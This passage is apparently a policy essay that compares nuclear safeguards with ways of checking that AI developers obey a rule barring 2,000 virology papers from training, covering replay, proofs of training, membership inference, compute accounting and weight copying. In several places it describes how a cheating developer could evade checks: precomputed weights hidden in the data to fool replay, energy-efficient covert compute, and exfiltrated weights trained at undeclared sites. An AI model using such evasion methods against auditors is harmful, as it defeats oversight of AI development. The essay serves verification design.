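Sampling at random also wastes effort on ordinary steps. Xia, Xu and Wang tried concentrating checks on steps where the developer's records showed unusual changes in the loss or the weights. This flagged 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. It shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two cases with false learning rates, but lengthened an audit for skipped updates by 38%. A developer who cheats carefully could also seal false records that look ordinary.

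*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, warns that an intact chain of hashes and an exact replay show that nobody altered the record and that others can regenerate it, but not that the record came from the training procedure it describes. For a language model, the verifier therefore has to follow the chain of checkpoints from the prescribed starting weights to the model in use. If the developer fine-tunes the model after the last recorded checkpoint, an audit of everything before that point will still succeed.

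### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Replay requires the developer to show someone its data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running parts of training in a data centre that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also prefers re-running training in an isolated facility, with cryptographic proofs as a fallback if they mature.

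A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets a verifier check that someone carried out a specified calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. To prove that a developer followed a data rule, the calculation must tie every batch to the committed dataset and every set of weights to the one before. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a scheme of this kind for fine-tuning. The proof covers every step rather than a sample, so if the developer used a document from outside the approved set, or skipped or reordered an update, it would fail except with negligible probability.

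The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of time and memory to produce. *zkDL* (2023), an early system, needed less than a second per update, but for a network of only 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports 122 to 249 seconds per LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 30-day run would occupy the same chips for about 82 years. Proving a single step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one graphics processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

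*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving less. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. However, the proof does not establish what data the model learned from.

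Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs of training could become affordable. In their design, the developer would commit to intermediate results during training, independent devices would record traffic between the machines, and the developer would later prove randomly chosen pieces of the training. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a proof of concept is about three years away. The design still has thirteen open problems. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, though its designers consider both increasingly important. Because it relies on samples, it could miss a small violation, as replay can.

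### Asking the model about a single text

If the developer kept no transcript, an inspector can try membership inference, which tests whether a finished model was trained on a particular text. The inspector measures how well the model predicts the text, ideally compared with a reference model that wasn't trained on it. Researchers commonly summarise the test's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one that wasn't in it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

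Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well the best attacks could perform. They tested models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using 128 reference models for each attack. When models trained once on a typical amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeating data increased the AUC, which rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

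In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced a little of the data with new documents. A coin flip decided which document in each of 7,814 matched pairs was included. The institute's own run, which was identical apart from those replacements, provided a nearly perfect reference model.

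The AUC was 0.767 for documents that the model had seen once. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the seen ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised that to 31.4%. Without a reference model, the results were close to chance.

Groups of documents were much easier to detect. The researchers would need 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need 87 pairs if their only reference was the checkpoint from before the final stage.

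By this measure, 2,000 virology papers are plenty. At the 1% threshold, the inspector would expect about 20 flags if the developer had used none of the papers, and about 76 if it had used them all once. A total near 76 would be suspicious, even though each flag alone would be weak evidence.

Allowed data can raise the total too. Training on arXiv papers made Banaei and colleagues' model better at predicting other arXiv papers that they never added to its training data. This improvement was larger than the additional improvement on papers the model had seen. A developer that used permitted virology textbooks might therefore look guilty. To rule out this explanation, the inspector needs similar papers that the model certainly didn't see, and these may be hard to find.

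A model's memory of a text also fades. Documents seen in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, which lasted only about 24,000 updates. Further training to turn the model into an assistant caused less fading and left 89% of the average effect. An inspector with genuine checkpoints from around the time the model saw a text would have a much stronger signal than one with only the finished model.

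### Swipes for undeclared material

The closest nuclear equivalent is environmental sampling, which the IAEA adopted in the 1990s to look for undeclared nuclear work. An inspector wipes surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium and plutonium. The laboratory can measure the isotopes in a uranium oxide particle one micrometre across, which weighs about six trillionths of a gram, and tell whether the uranium is enriched.

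A particle is much better evidence than a membership score. A laboratory can measure the particle's isotopes directly, without building a second plant for comparison, and one particle can be enough to start an investigation. A document used once in training leaves only a slight change spread over billions of weights.

Swipe samples can also mislead. In 2003, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared any such material. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. The agency compared them with particles from parts that Pakistan supplied, and in 2005 it concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of them. The laboratory had correctly identified the uranium but could not tell who had enriched it. Permitted textbooks could similarly mislead an inspector of training data about where a model's knowledge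 came from.

A negative result from either method is less informative than a positive one. An inspector may swipe the wrong room, or reach the right one after someone has cleaned it. At the thresholds above, membership inference misses most individual documents even when the tester has an almost perfect reference model. It is more useful for deciding where to look, or for supporting a case about a whole collection, than for certifying that a developer followed a rule.

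### After a gap in the log

Suppose the monitor on the data loader fails on day 40 of the virology example and comes back on day 43. When a seal breaks, nuclear inspectors can measure the plutonium again to check whether any is missing. An inspector of training data could load the checkpoint from day 40, replay the three days of training and compare the result with the checkpoint from day 43.

If every step replays exactly, the declared batches account for the whole change in the weights, so what happened while the monitor was off hardly matters for this model. In one respect, replay is better than remeasuring uranium, because remeasurement can't show what anyone did with the uranium in the meantime.

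However, the developer must have saved more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* specifies that a checkpoint also needs the two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps for each weight, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data. If any of these is missing, the replay can diverge from the original training run even if the developer was honest. For a 405-billion-parameter model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights alone at about 810 gigabytes. If each running average takes four bytes, the full checkpoint comes to about 4 terabytes.

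| What the developer saved | What the inspector can find out |
|---|---|
| Full checkpoints and data, with the data and their order committed before the gap | Whether the declared data explain the whole change in the weights |
| Full checkpoints and data, but no earlier commitment | Whether the data could explain the change, though the developer may have chosen them afterwards |
| Full checkpoints, but not the data | Whether memorization of particular suspect texts rose during the gap |
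| Only the finished model | What membership inference can suggest |

In the virology example, the developer committed to the corpus and its order on day 8, so the inspector would be in the best of these positions. The inspector would be in a weaker one if the developer had changed its data during the run without making a new commitment.

Replaying all the training in the gap could still take a lot of computation. Three days of training on 10,000 chips is 30,000 chip-days of work, which would take a verifier with 1,000 similar chips a month. Checkpoints saved during the gap would let several verifiers replay different parts at once. Verifiers could also replay only a sample of the steps, but they might then miss undeclared data in the steps they skipped. If the replay is approximate, the tolerance might also hide a small amount of added data.

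Replay restores knowledge only of the model whose checkpoints the inspector has. During those three days, the developer could have copied the corpus or used some of the chips to train another model on the barred papers. The saved files would contain no sign of either, so the inspector would have the same problem that nuclear inspectors have with Iran's centrifuges.

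## The case for counting computation instead of data

Training a second model in secret would at least use up chip time, because a chip can't run at full capacity on two models at once. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had, and how long each one ran, could look for hours beyond what the declared work would need. This is called compute accounting. Its supporters treat chips and their operating time as the counterpart of plutonium, because chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and each one can do a limited amount of computation in a day.

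### Iraq's accurate books

The argument starts from the failure of nuclear inspections in Iraq. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, and found it all there. They had no general right to look inside the other buildings on the site. In some of those buildings, and at places Iraq had never declared, scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb, mainly with large electromagnets. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them sweeping rights of access.

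In 1993 the agency began a review it called Programme 93+2 because it wanted proposals within two years. Some of the resulting measures, such as swipe sampling in places inspectors could already enter, needed no new legal authority. The rest went into the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state with a protocol must declare many things that contain no plutonium or enriched uranium, including its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and the factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for an inspection.

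Weighing Iraq's declared fuel more accurately would not have revealed its undeclared nuclear work, so the International Atomic Energy Agency began to track equipment as well. A ledger of training data has the same weakness as the accounts for Tuwaitha, because it covers only what developers declare. In AI, the equipment to track would be the chips.

### Why chips are easier to count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp, Marks, Brundage and Heim, compares the resources that inspectors could count. They look for a resource that is hard to hide because it takes up a lot of space, and that has few uses outside large-scale AI, so that inspectors needn't intrude on everyone else.

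| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Data is harder to track than computation mainly because it takes up so little space. At four bytes a token, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, while the chips needed to train a large model on it fill a building.

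Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools and also chose hardware as the thing to count. Nuclear plants list their nuclear material at each stocktake, and her equivalent is a "Hardware Inventory Report" covering a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage drives (but not the files on them), networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one. She is more optimistic about a shared database of public information on AI, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission.

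Even with a perfect hardware inventory, inspectors would know only what a developer owned. They would also need to know how the chips had been used.

### Shavit's snapshots

Much of the work on that problem goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit compares AI chips to centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how their owner runs them. His scheme has three parts.

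The first part of the scheme is on the chip. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory, and records a hash of the copy. The timing is random because a developer who knew it could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand. The second part is at the data centre, where the developer keeps a training transcript of every run. For each recorded hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights, and the inspector tests it by replaying segments. In the third part, governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

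Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses some of them for a forbidden run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which it completes in 30 days. Even at full speed this takes about 115,000 chip-days, so at least 3,800 chips must take part, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 will hold at least one by the end of the month. A chip picked at random then has a 3.6% chance of holding the evidence, and 63 picks are enough for a 90% chance of finding it:

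1 − (1 − 0.036)<sup>63</sup> ≈ 0.90

That is about 770 chips a year, or fewer than one in a hundred. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of this size in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A snapshot proves only how much training had taken place when the chip recorded it, and a run that barely exceeds the limit may end before a chip records a snapshot past that point. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, but a regulator could set the limit at half the amount it cares about.

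Shavit's scheme counts computation, but it also lets the inspector check whether the data followed a rule, such as one against code for cyberattacks, because the developer has to explain each snapshot with a transcript. This works only for runs large enough to turn up in the sample. Shavit accepts that small runs will go undetected, and he doesn't want governments to monitor people's home computers to catch them.

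### Four claims and six ways to check them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expands the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations into four claims that an inspector has to verify. Each rules out a different way of breaking the virology rule.

| Claim to verify | Violation it would rule out |
|---|---|
| The developer really did the work it declared | It declares a veterinary textbook and trains on barred papers |
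| The declared work follows the rules | It lists a barred paper openly and hopes that nobody notices |
| The known data centres did no other large-scale work | It feeds in the papers through a second data loader |
| There are no unknown large data centres | It trains on the papers at a secret site |

The first claim corresponds to correctness and the last two to completeness. A developer that wants to cheat will falsify whichever claim inspectors check least well, so strong checks on the other three won't stop it. Some rules need fewer checks. If a treaty only capped the number of chips a company could own, inspectors could check only the last claim.

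Baker and his colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that sign a record of what they run, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to support all four claims by itself, so that inspectors still have evidence if another layer fails. Compute accounting belongs to the sensor layer and addresses the third claim.

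This system covers "large-scale" computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The violations in the table are very small by that standard.

### A balance in operations

The amount of computation in a training run is fairly easy to estimate. For each token, a standard language model does about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight), one multiplication and one addition. Working out the gradient takes about twice as much again. The total is therefore

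operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 200 billion parameters and a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is what the developer says it used. The inspector compares it with what the chips could have supplied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for this side of the account, which it suggests cloud companies could use to report each customer's computing to the US government twice a year:

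operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations per second, so the declared run should take 6 million seconds, or 69 days.

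The difference between the two sides is the equivalent of MUF. If it comes to 1% of the declared run, the inspector can't account for 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, enough to train the same model on another 200 billion tokens. A gap this small rules out secretly training a second model of the same size on a similar corpus, which would have left a gap of about 100%, or training the first on another trillion tokens, which would have left one of 5%. But the same number of operations could train a smaller model, with 10 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens.

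The limit is far too loose for the virology rule. The 2,000 papers total 20 million tokens, and a 1% gap is ten thousand times that size. The whole cluster could train on all of them once in six seconds.

Even a gap of zero would not show that the developer had obeyed the rule. If the developer replaced 20 million tokens of veterinary text in the corpus with the barred papers, the number of operations would be the same, because the formula depends on the number of tokens and not on their content. Compute accounting can expose large additions but not substitutions. To catch those, an inspector would have to replay segments of the run or examine the data. This limitation matters most if very small datasets can do harm.

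Counting computation makes those other checks harder to cheat. A developer needs computing power to search for a false dataset that fits its weights, and an inspector who has accounted for nearly all of the developer's chips knows that it had little left for that search.

### How fast should the chips have been?

Nobody can measure utilisation directly. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. An inspector therefore has to estimate how efficient the declared run could have been, and an estimate that is too high or too low causes problems.

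If the inspector assumes 40% utilization and the developer reaches 44% without disclosing it, the declared run takes 63 days instead of 69. The developer could use the remaining six days to train the model on another 2 trillion tokens, and the accounts would still balance. The inspector could guard against this by assuming 50%, but an honest developer that reached only 40% could then account for just 56 of its 69 days and would have to explain how it used its chips for the other 13. By comparison, the expected error at a plutonium reprocessing plant is about 1%.

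Baker and his colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the utilisation that the inspector assumes, possibly with compensation. They point out that developers already commonly reach about 50% in training, which limits how much faster anyone could secretly go. Alternatively, they suggest that the inspector could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or check whether the power rises and falls as expected for the declared work.

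A developer might also inflate its declared computation by claiming to have run a job more often than it did or by padding its code with pointless instructions. Two proposed checks are searching for duplicate jobs and using software to find calculations whose results are never needed, though padding is expected to be hard to rule out.

Baker has since helped to test whether operations can be estimated from power. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy an Nvidia A100 chip needs for one operation, and found that it varied about 25-fold with the numbers' format and values. A cheat can therefore do the declared work with unusually little energy and use the remainder for hidden work, leaving the total on the meter unchanged. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's entire capacity,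 even if the inspector had checked the number format of the declared work. With all the further restrictions they considered combined, the maximum hidden work fell to about 6% of capacity. But those restrictions include knowing the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet verify, and assuming that the hidden work resembles the AI workloads they measured.

So a gap of 1% looks optimistic for power readings alone. Baker and his colleagues anticipated something like this in the original proposal, recommending external sensors mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Those could include a limit on the size of training runs, but not a ban on particular texts.

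### Devices that nobody has built

Another objection is that much of the equipment doesn't exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges this and warns that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The security features in today's chips have a poor record, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

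Baker and his colleagues reply that taps and sensors can sit outside the chips, so inspectors could add some of them to existing data centres. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to its first Gemini models. However, a government could restrict a violation to a small, loyal group, and there will be fewer people to ask as AI takes over more of the work.

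Researchers have now tested some of the missing devices in the laboratory. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip and recorded the current while the chip answered queries or sat idle. Software that had learned only from these recordings then caught nearly all the training that Kimpson tried to disguise, including all 188 bursts slipped in between answers, with a typical delay of three seconds. But if the operator secretly runs some training while the inspector makes the original recordings, the software may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

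Counting computation would suit a data centre whose owner has promised to do no training. But where training is allowed, a batch of prohibited text would presumably look much like any other batch.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes bringing data back into the accounts by having the inspector hash and timestamp all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched this record. It would then have to explain any barred papers that arrived over the network during the run, but might not have to explain those already on the drives when recording began.

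### Chips that nobody declared

The hardest objection to answer is that, as in Iraq, inspectors can monitor only what they know about, and a developer may have chips they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

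Satellites can find the larger sites. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling plant looks out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates assume no concealment. If someone is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even at the lower figure, the site would match the cluster in the worked example and could repeat the entire 69-day run.

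Supporters of counting computation propose controlling the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few producers, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. They would then have a verified total for new chips, which the IAEA lacks for Iran's centrifuges. The total would not cover chips already sold, but any hidden stock would stop growing, and Shavit expects older chips to matter less as faster ones replace them.

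But the amount of computation worth hiding will also shrink, because better algorithms keep reducing how much is needed to reach a given level of ability, whereas a bomb will need as much plutonium in 2040 as it does now. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of the system do. Baker and his colleagues accept that no limit on computing can hold indefinitely. They want verification to cover the most advanced models long enough for others to understand the new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

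That is a sensible aim for a treaty on the largest training runs, but a hidden site used to break the virology rule could be tiny from the beginning. Someone with a copy of the 200-billion-parameter model could train it on all 2,000 papers in about ten minutes, using the hundred chips in that shipping container at 40% utilisation.

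## The case that copying defeats the comparison

To train a stolen model in a hidden shipping container on the virology papers, someone would need copies of both the model and the papers. Making those copies would leave no gap in the developer's accounts. Sceptics of the nuclear comparison see this as its basic flaw, because copying a file, unlike stealing plutonium, removes nothing from the owner's stock.

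### What the critics object to

Most objections to an "IAEA for AI" have little to do with data. Horowitz and Kahn make three in their AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The first is that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas states care most about nuclear technology as a weapon. The second is that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. The third is that AI has no "excludable" input, one that its owners can keep from everyone else, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium.

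In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argues that nobody has yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe, and that states won't act together until they agree on the threat. In a Chatham House comment, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk at the time. They preferred other models, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

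These arguments are mostly about whether the world needs such an agency and what it should regulate, so they don't affect the accounting. A treaty that bars 2,000 virology papers from training would still need a way to check compliance, even if AI is a general-purpose technology and experts disagree about its dangers.

The point about excludable inputs is relevant to data. In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They consider chips the closest equivalent in AI, but a poor one, given reports of large-scale smuggling to China. Technical knowledge is even harder to control, since people can copy and share it indefinitely, and trained models are software that companies have commercial reasons to spread. Afina and Lewis add that nuclear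 materials have unique signatures, so inspectors can find tiny traces, whereas AI is intangible and difficult or impossible to contain.

Horowitz and Kahn write about knowledge and models, and Afina and Lewis about AI in general, but the argument applies at least as well to training data. A policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague is unusual in naming data, which it lists with algorithms and computing power as "more elusive" than nuclear material. That is only partly right. Software can count files more exactly than any laboratory can measure plutonium, but nobody can count the copies made of them.

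Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a different objection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but testers who look for a dangerous ability in a model can't prove that the ability is absent. This weakens the case for an agency that relies on testing models, but not the case for keeping records of training data. If anything, it makes those records more valuable, because inspectors who can't rule out an ability have more reason to check what the model was trained on.

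*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Learning that a successful nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Krawec complains that critics often reject the idea at an organisational level without examining the agency's individual tools. That complaint seems fair, and the copying objection is much clearer when applied to one tool, the material balance.

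### A theft that leaves the count unchanged

Suppose a store holds 1,000 files, and none officially arrive or leave during the year. One evening an employee copies a file onto a portable drive and takes it home. The next stocktake finds 1,000 files, so

MUF = (1,000 + 0 − 0) − 1,000 = 0

If the store had held 1,000 fuel assemblies and the employee had taken one, the stocktake would have found 999 and MUF would have been 1.

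| What happens in secret | Fuel assemblies: found, MUF | Files: found, MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000, MUF 0 | 1,000, MUF 0 |
| Someone moves one out | 999, MUF 1 | 999, MUF 1 |
| Someone copies one out | Impossible | 1,000, MUF 0 |
| Someone uses one | 999, MUF 1 (dissolved for its plutonium) | 1,000, MUF 0 (read into a training run) |

The result for files would still be zero if the employee had copied all 1,000. Counting more carefully wouldn't help, because the count is already correct. Unlike a thief at a reprocessing plant, someone who copies a file has no loss to hide.

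The equation works for plutonium because matter is conserved. The IAEA has a fixed list of reasons a stock may rise or fall, and most of them are transfers from one area to another. The main exception is "nuclear production", the entry for new plutonium that forms in a reactor. But a reactor can't make plutonium without using up uranium, which the operator records as a "nuclear loss". The amount of plutonium also depends on how much power the reactor generated, so inspectors can check one figure against the other. The list has no entry for copying because nobody can copy plutonium.

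A ledger of data could add an entry for copying, which an honest developer would need for backups and for moving a corpus between data centres. But that entry would have no counterpart elsewhere in the accounts. When a plant ships plutonium, its stock falls, so a receiver who hides the delivery leaves an unexplained loss at the plant that shipped it. Copying a file reduces nobody's stock, so if the person who made the copy doesn't report it, every entry in every declared ledger remains true.

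Training on a file, like copying it, doesn't change the accounts. Used reactor fuel contains less uranium-235 than fresh fuel, but a file is unchanged even after a model has been trained on it ten times. An inspector therefore can't tell from the stored data whether, or how often, the developer trained on a document.

### Integrity and exclusivity

A matching hash establishes integrity, meaning that a file has not changed since the inspector last checked it. The hash would match however many copies existed, so it cannot establish exclusivity, meaning that nobody else holds the file.

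An intact seal on a nuclear container is evidence both that the material is still inside and that it isn't anywhere else, because the same material can't be in two places at once. The IAEA relies on this at reactors that run for long periods, such as 18 months, between refuellings. If the reactor core has stayed under seal since the last physical check, inspectors don't re-verify the fuel inside it that year. They use the operator's list from the earlier loading and examine the fuel when the operator next opens the core. As long as the seal holds, they can conclude that the fuel is in the reactor and not on its way to a secret reprocessing plant.

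Inspectors could get some of the same assurance for data by locking a disconnected drive in a sealed box, so that nobody could copy it without breaking the seal. But the seal wouldn't affect earlier copies, and the developer couldn't train on the data while the drive was in the box. Once the drive is reconnected, anyone with legitimate access can copy it without touching a seal. Encryption reduces the problem to controlling the key, but the key is a short file that someone can also copy.

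Exclusivity also cannot be recovered. Inspectors who return to a plutonium store after a long absence can measure the plutonium to find out whether any is missing. If they return to a data store and find every hash intact, they still cannot tell whether the data was copied. They have no verified total of copies to check against, the same problem the IAEA has with Iran's centrifuges.

How much copying matters depends on the rule. A treaty might confine some dangerous laboratory results to a few licensed stores, so that possession anywhere else was a violation. Copying would then defeat a material balance completely, because the balance can't detect an unauthorized copy. The virology rule restricts only what developers may do with the 2,000 papers. Journals have already published them and libraries everywhere hold them, so nobody could have exclusive possession.

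### Guarding the run instead of the store

Supporters of data accounting have a good reply if the rule covers training. Copies of a barred paper break no such rule until somebody trains a model on one, so inspectors should focus on the training run and worry much less about stored copies. Full nuclear accounting likewise starts after the mine, at a defined "starting point of safeguards", and states may report some trade in uranium ore concentrate only voluntarily.

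Moving the boundary to the training run restores something like conservation, because training on a file changes the model, even though the file stays the same. In the toy model with a single weight, suppose w starts at 0 and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from w. The declared batch, {2, 4}, has a gradient of 0 − 3 = −3, so w rises to 0.3. The developer then secretly trains on one more example, 9. The gradient is now 0.3 − 9 = −8.7, so w rises by 0.87 to 1.17.

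An inspector who replays the declared batch gets 0.3, but the value in the developer's checkpoint is 1.17. The unexplained 0.87 is the counterpart of MUF. It doesn't depend on how many copies of the extra example exist, where the developer got it, or whether the developer has since deleted it. Replay is less exact with a real model, but unlike any count of the stored data, it measures something that a violation changes.

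*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge and data to the material that passes through it. On that comparison, the reply amounts to watching the centrifuges without trying to account for the uranium outside the plant. Nuclear inspectors would never accept this. It is reasonable for text only because the rule does not cover text that nobody trains on.

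### When the weights themselves are copied

A trained model is also a file. At two bytes per weight, the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Suppose the developer completes an honest run, and the inspector replays it and finds no discrepancy. An employee then leaves with a copy of the weights and trains it on the virology papers elsewhere. The inspector's conclusion about the original run is still correct, but there is now a second model that has almost all the abilities of the first and has also learned from the barred papers.

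The boundary around the run therefore has to stop things from leaving as well as entering. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, has inspectors check both that chips don't go missing and that nobody sneaks weights out on thumb drives. The first check is ordinary accounting, since a missing chip leaves an empty slot. For the second, inspectors would have to watch every way out of the building, because copying the weights would leave the originals unchanged.

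*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, for a data centre that both sides trust, limiting how much information can leave and using on-site staff who have little outside contact. This could work quite well where the developer only trains models. If outgoing traffic were capped at one gigabyte a day, sending out a 400-gigabyte model would take more than a year. A data centre that serves the public is much harder to close off. A hundred million answers a day, at 1,000 tokens each and four bytes a token, come to 400 gigabytes, so a cap loose enough for normal business would allow out as much data as the whole model every day.

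When developers publish their weights, as some do, inspectors have no exit to guard. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious parallel to this in nuclear proliferation. A state that gave away its plutonium would no longer have it, while a developer that releases a model still has it and can't recall the copies. Inspectors could still confirm that the published version came from a compliant run, and anyone could check a download's hash to confirm that it was the same model. Copying doesn't undermine these checks, since an exact copy of a compliant model is just as compliant. But if the treaty aims to keep the contents of the 2,000 papers out of every capable model, auditing the original run achieves little once the weights are public.

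A developer might also bring the altered weights back and pass them off as the product of the declared run. Replay would normally expose the sudden jump in the weights, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way around this. The declared "training" code overwrites the weights with values that the developer calculated beforehand and hid in the data, instead of computing a gradient update. The inspector's replay runs the same code on the same data, so it produces the same weights.

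To prevent this, inspectors would have to read the code as well as the data, or insist on standard code. The hidden values would take up only about half a per cent of an 80-terabyte corpus, but they would look like noise rather than text, so a search should find them unless the developer had disguised them well.

### When the run takes place somewhere else

Inspectors can draw a boundary only around the training runs they know about. A developer could copy its corpus to an undeclared site and train there, and inspectors would find no discrepancy in either the store or the declared run. The reply therefore still depends on completeness, because inspectors would have to know of every run instead of every copy.

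That is a real improvement for large violations. A developer can copy a corpus without anyone noticing, but inspectors have some chance of finding the chips it would need to train a large model from scratch. The improvement is much smaller when a developer starts from copied weights and trains them on a short list of papers, because little computation remains. Both tests therefore share a weakness. Guarding the run works best against a developer that has to do most of its training in the open, and a developer with a copy of a finished model doesn't have to.

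*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats finding secret sites as a problem of detection, and runs that developers split across several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Suppose one firm trains a model for a month and passes the weights to a second firm abroad, which continues the training. An inspector can match the first firm's last checkpoint to the second firm's starting point, much as the IAEA matches shipments to receipts. But the first firm could also send the same weights to a third firm without declaring it. A second delivery of plutonium would leave a shortage, whereas the first firm can send complete weights to both firms and still have its own copy.

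Copying also limits what inspectors can do once they find a violation. Daley argues that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A state that diverts plutonium still needs time to make weapon parts, which gives other governments a chance to respond. A finished model needs no such conversion, and a developer that deletes it in front of inspectors may have kept another copy.

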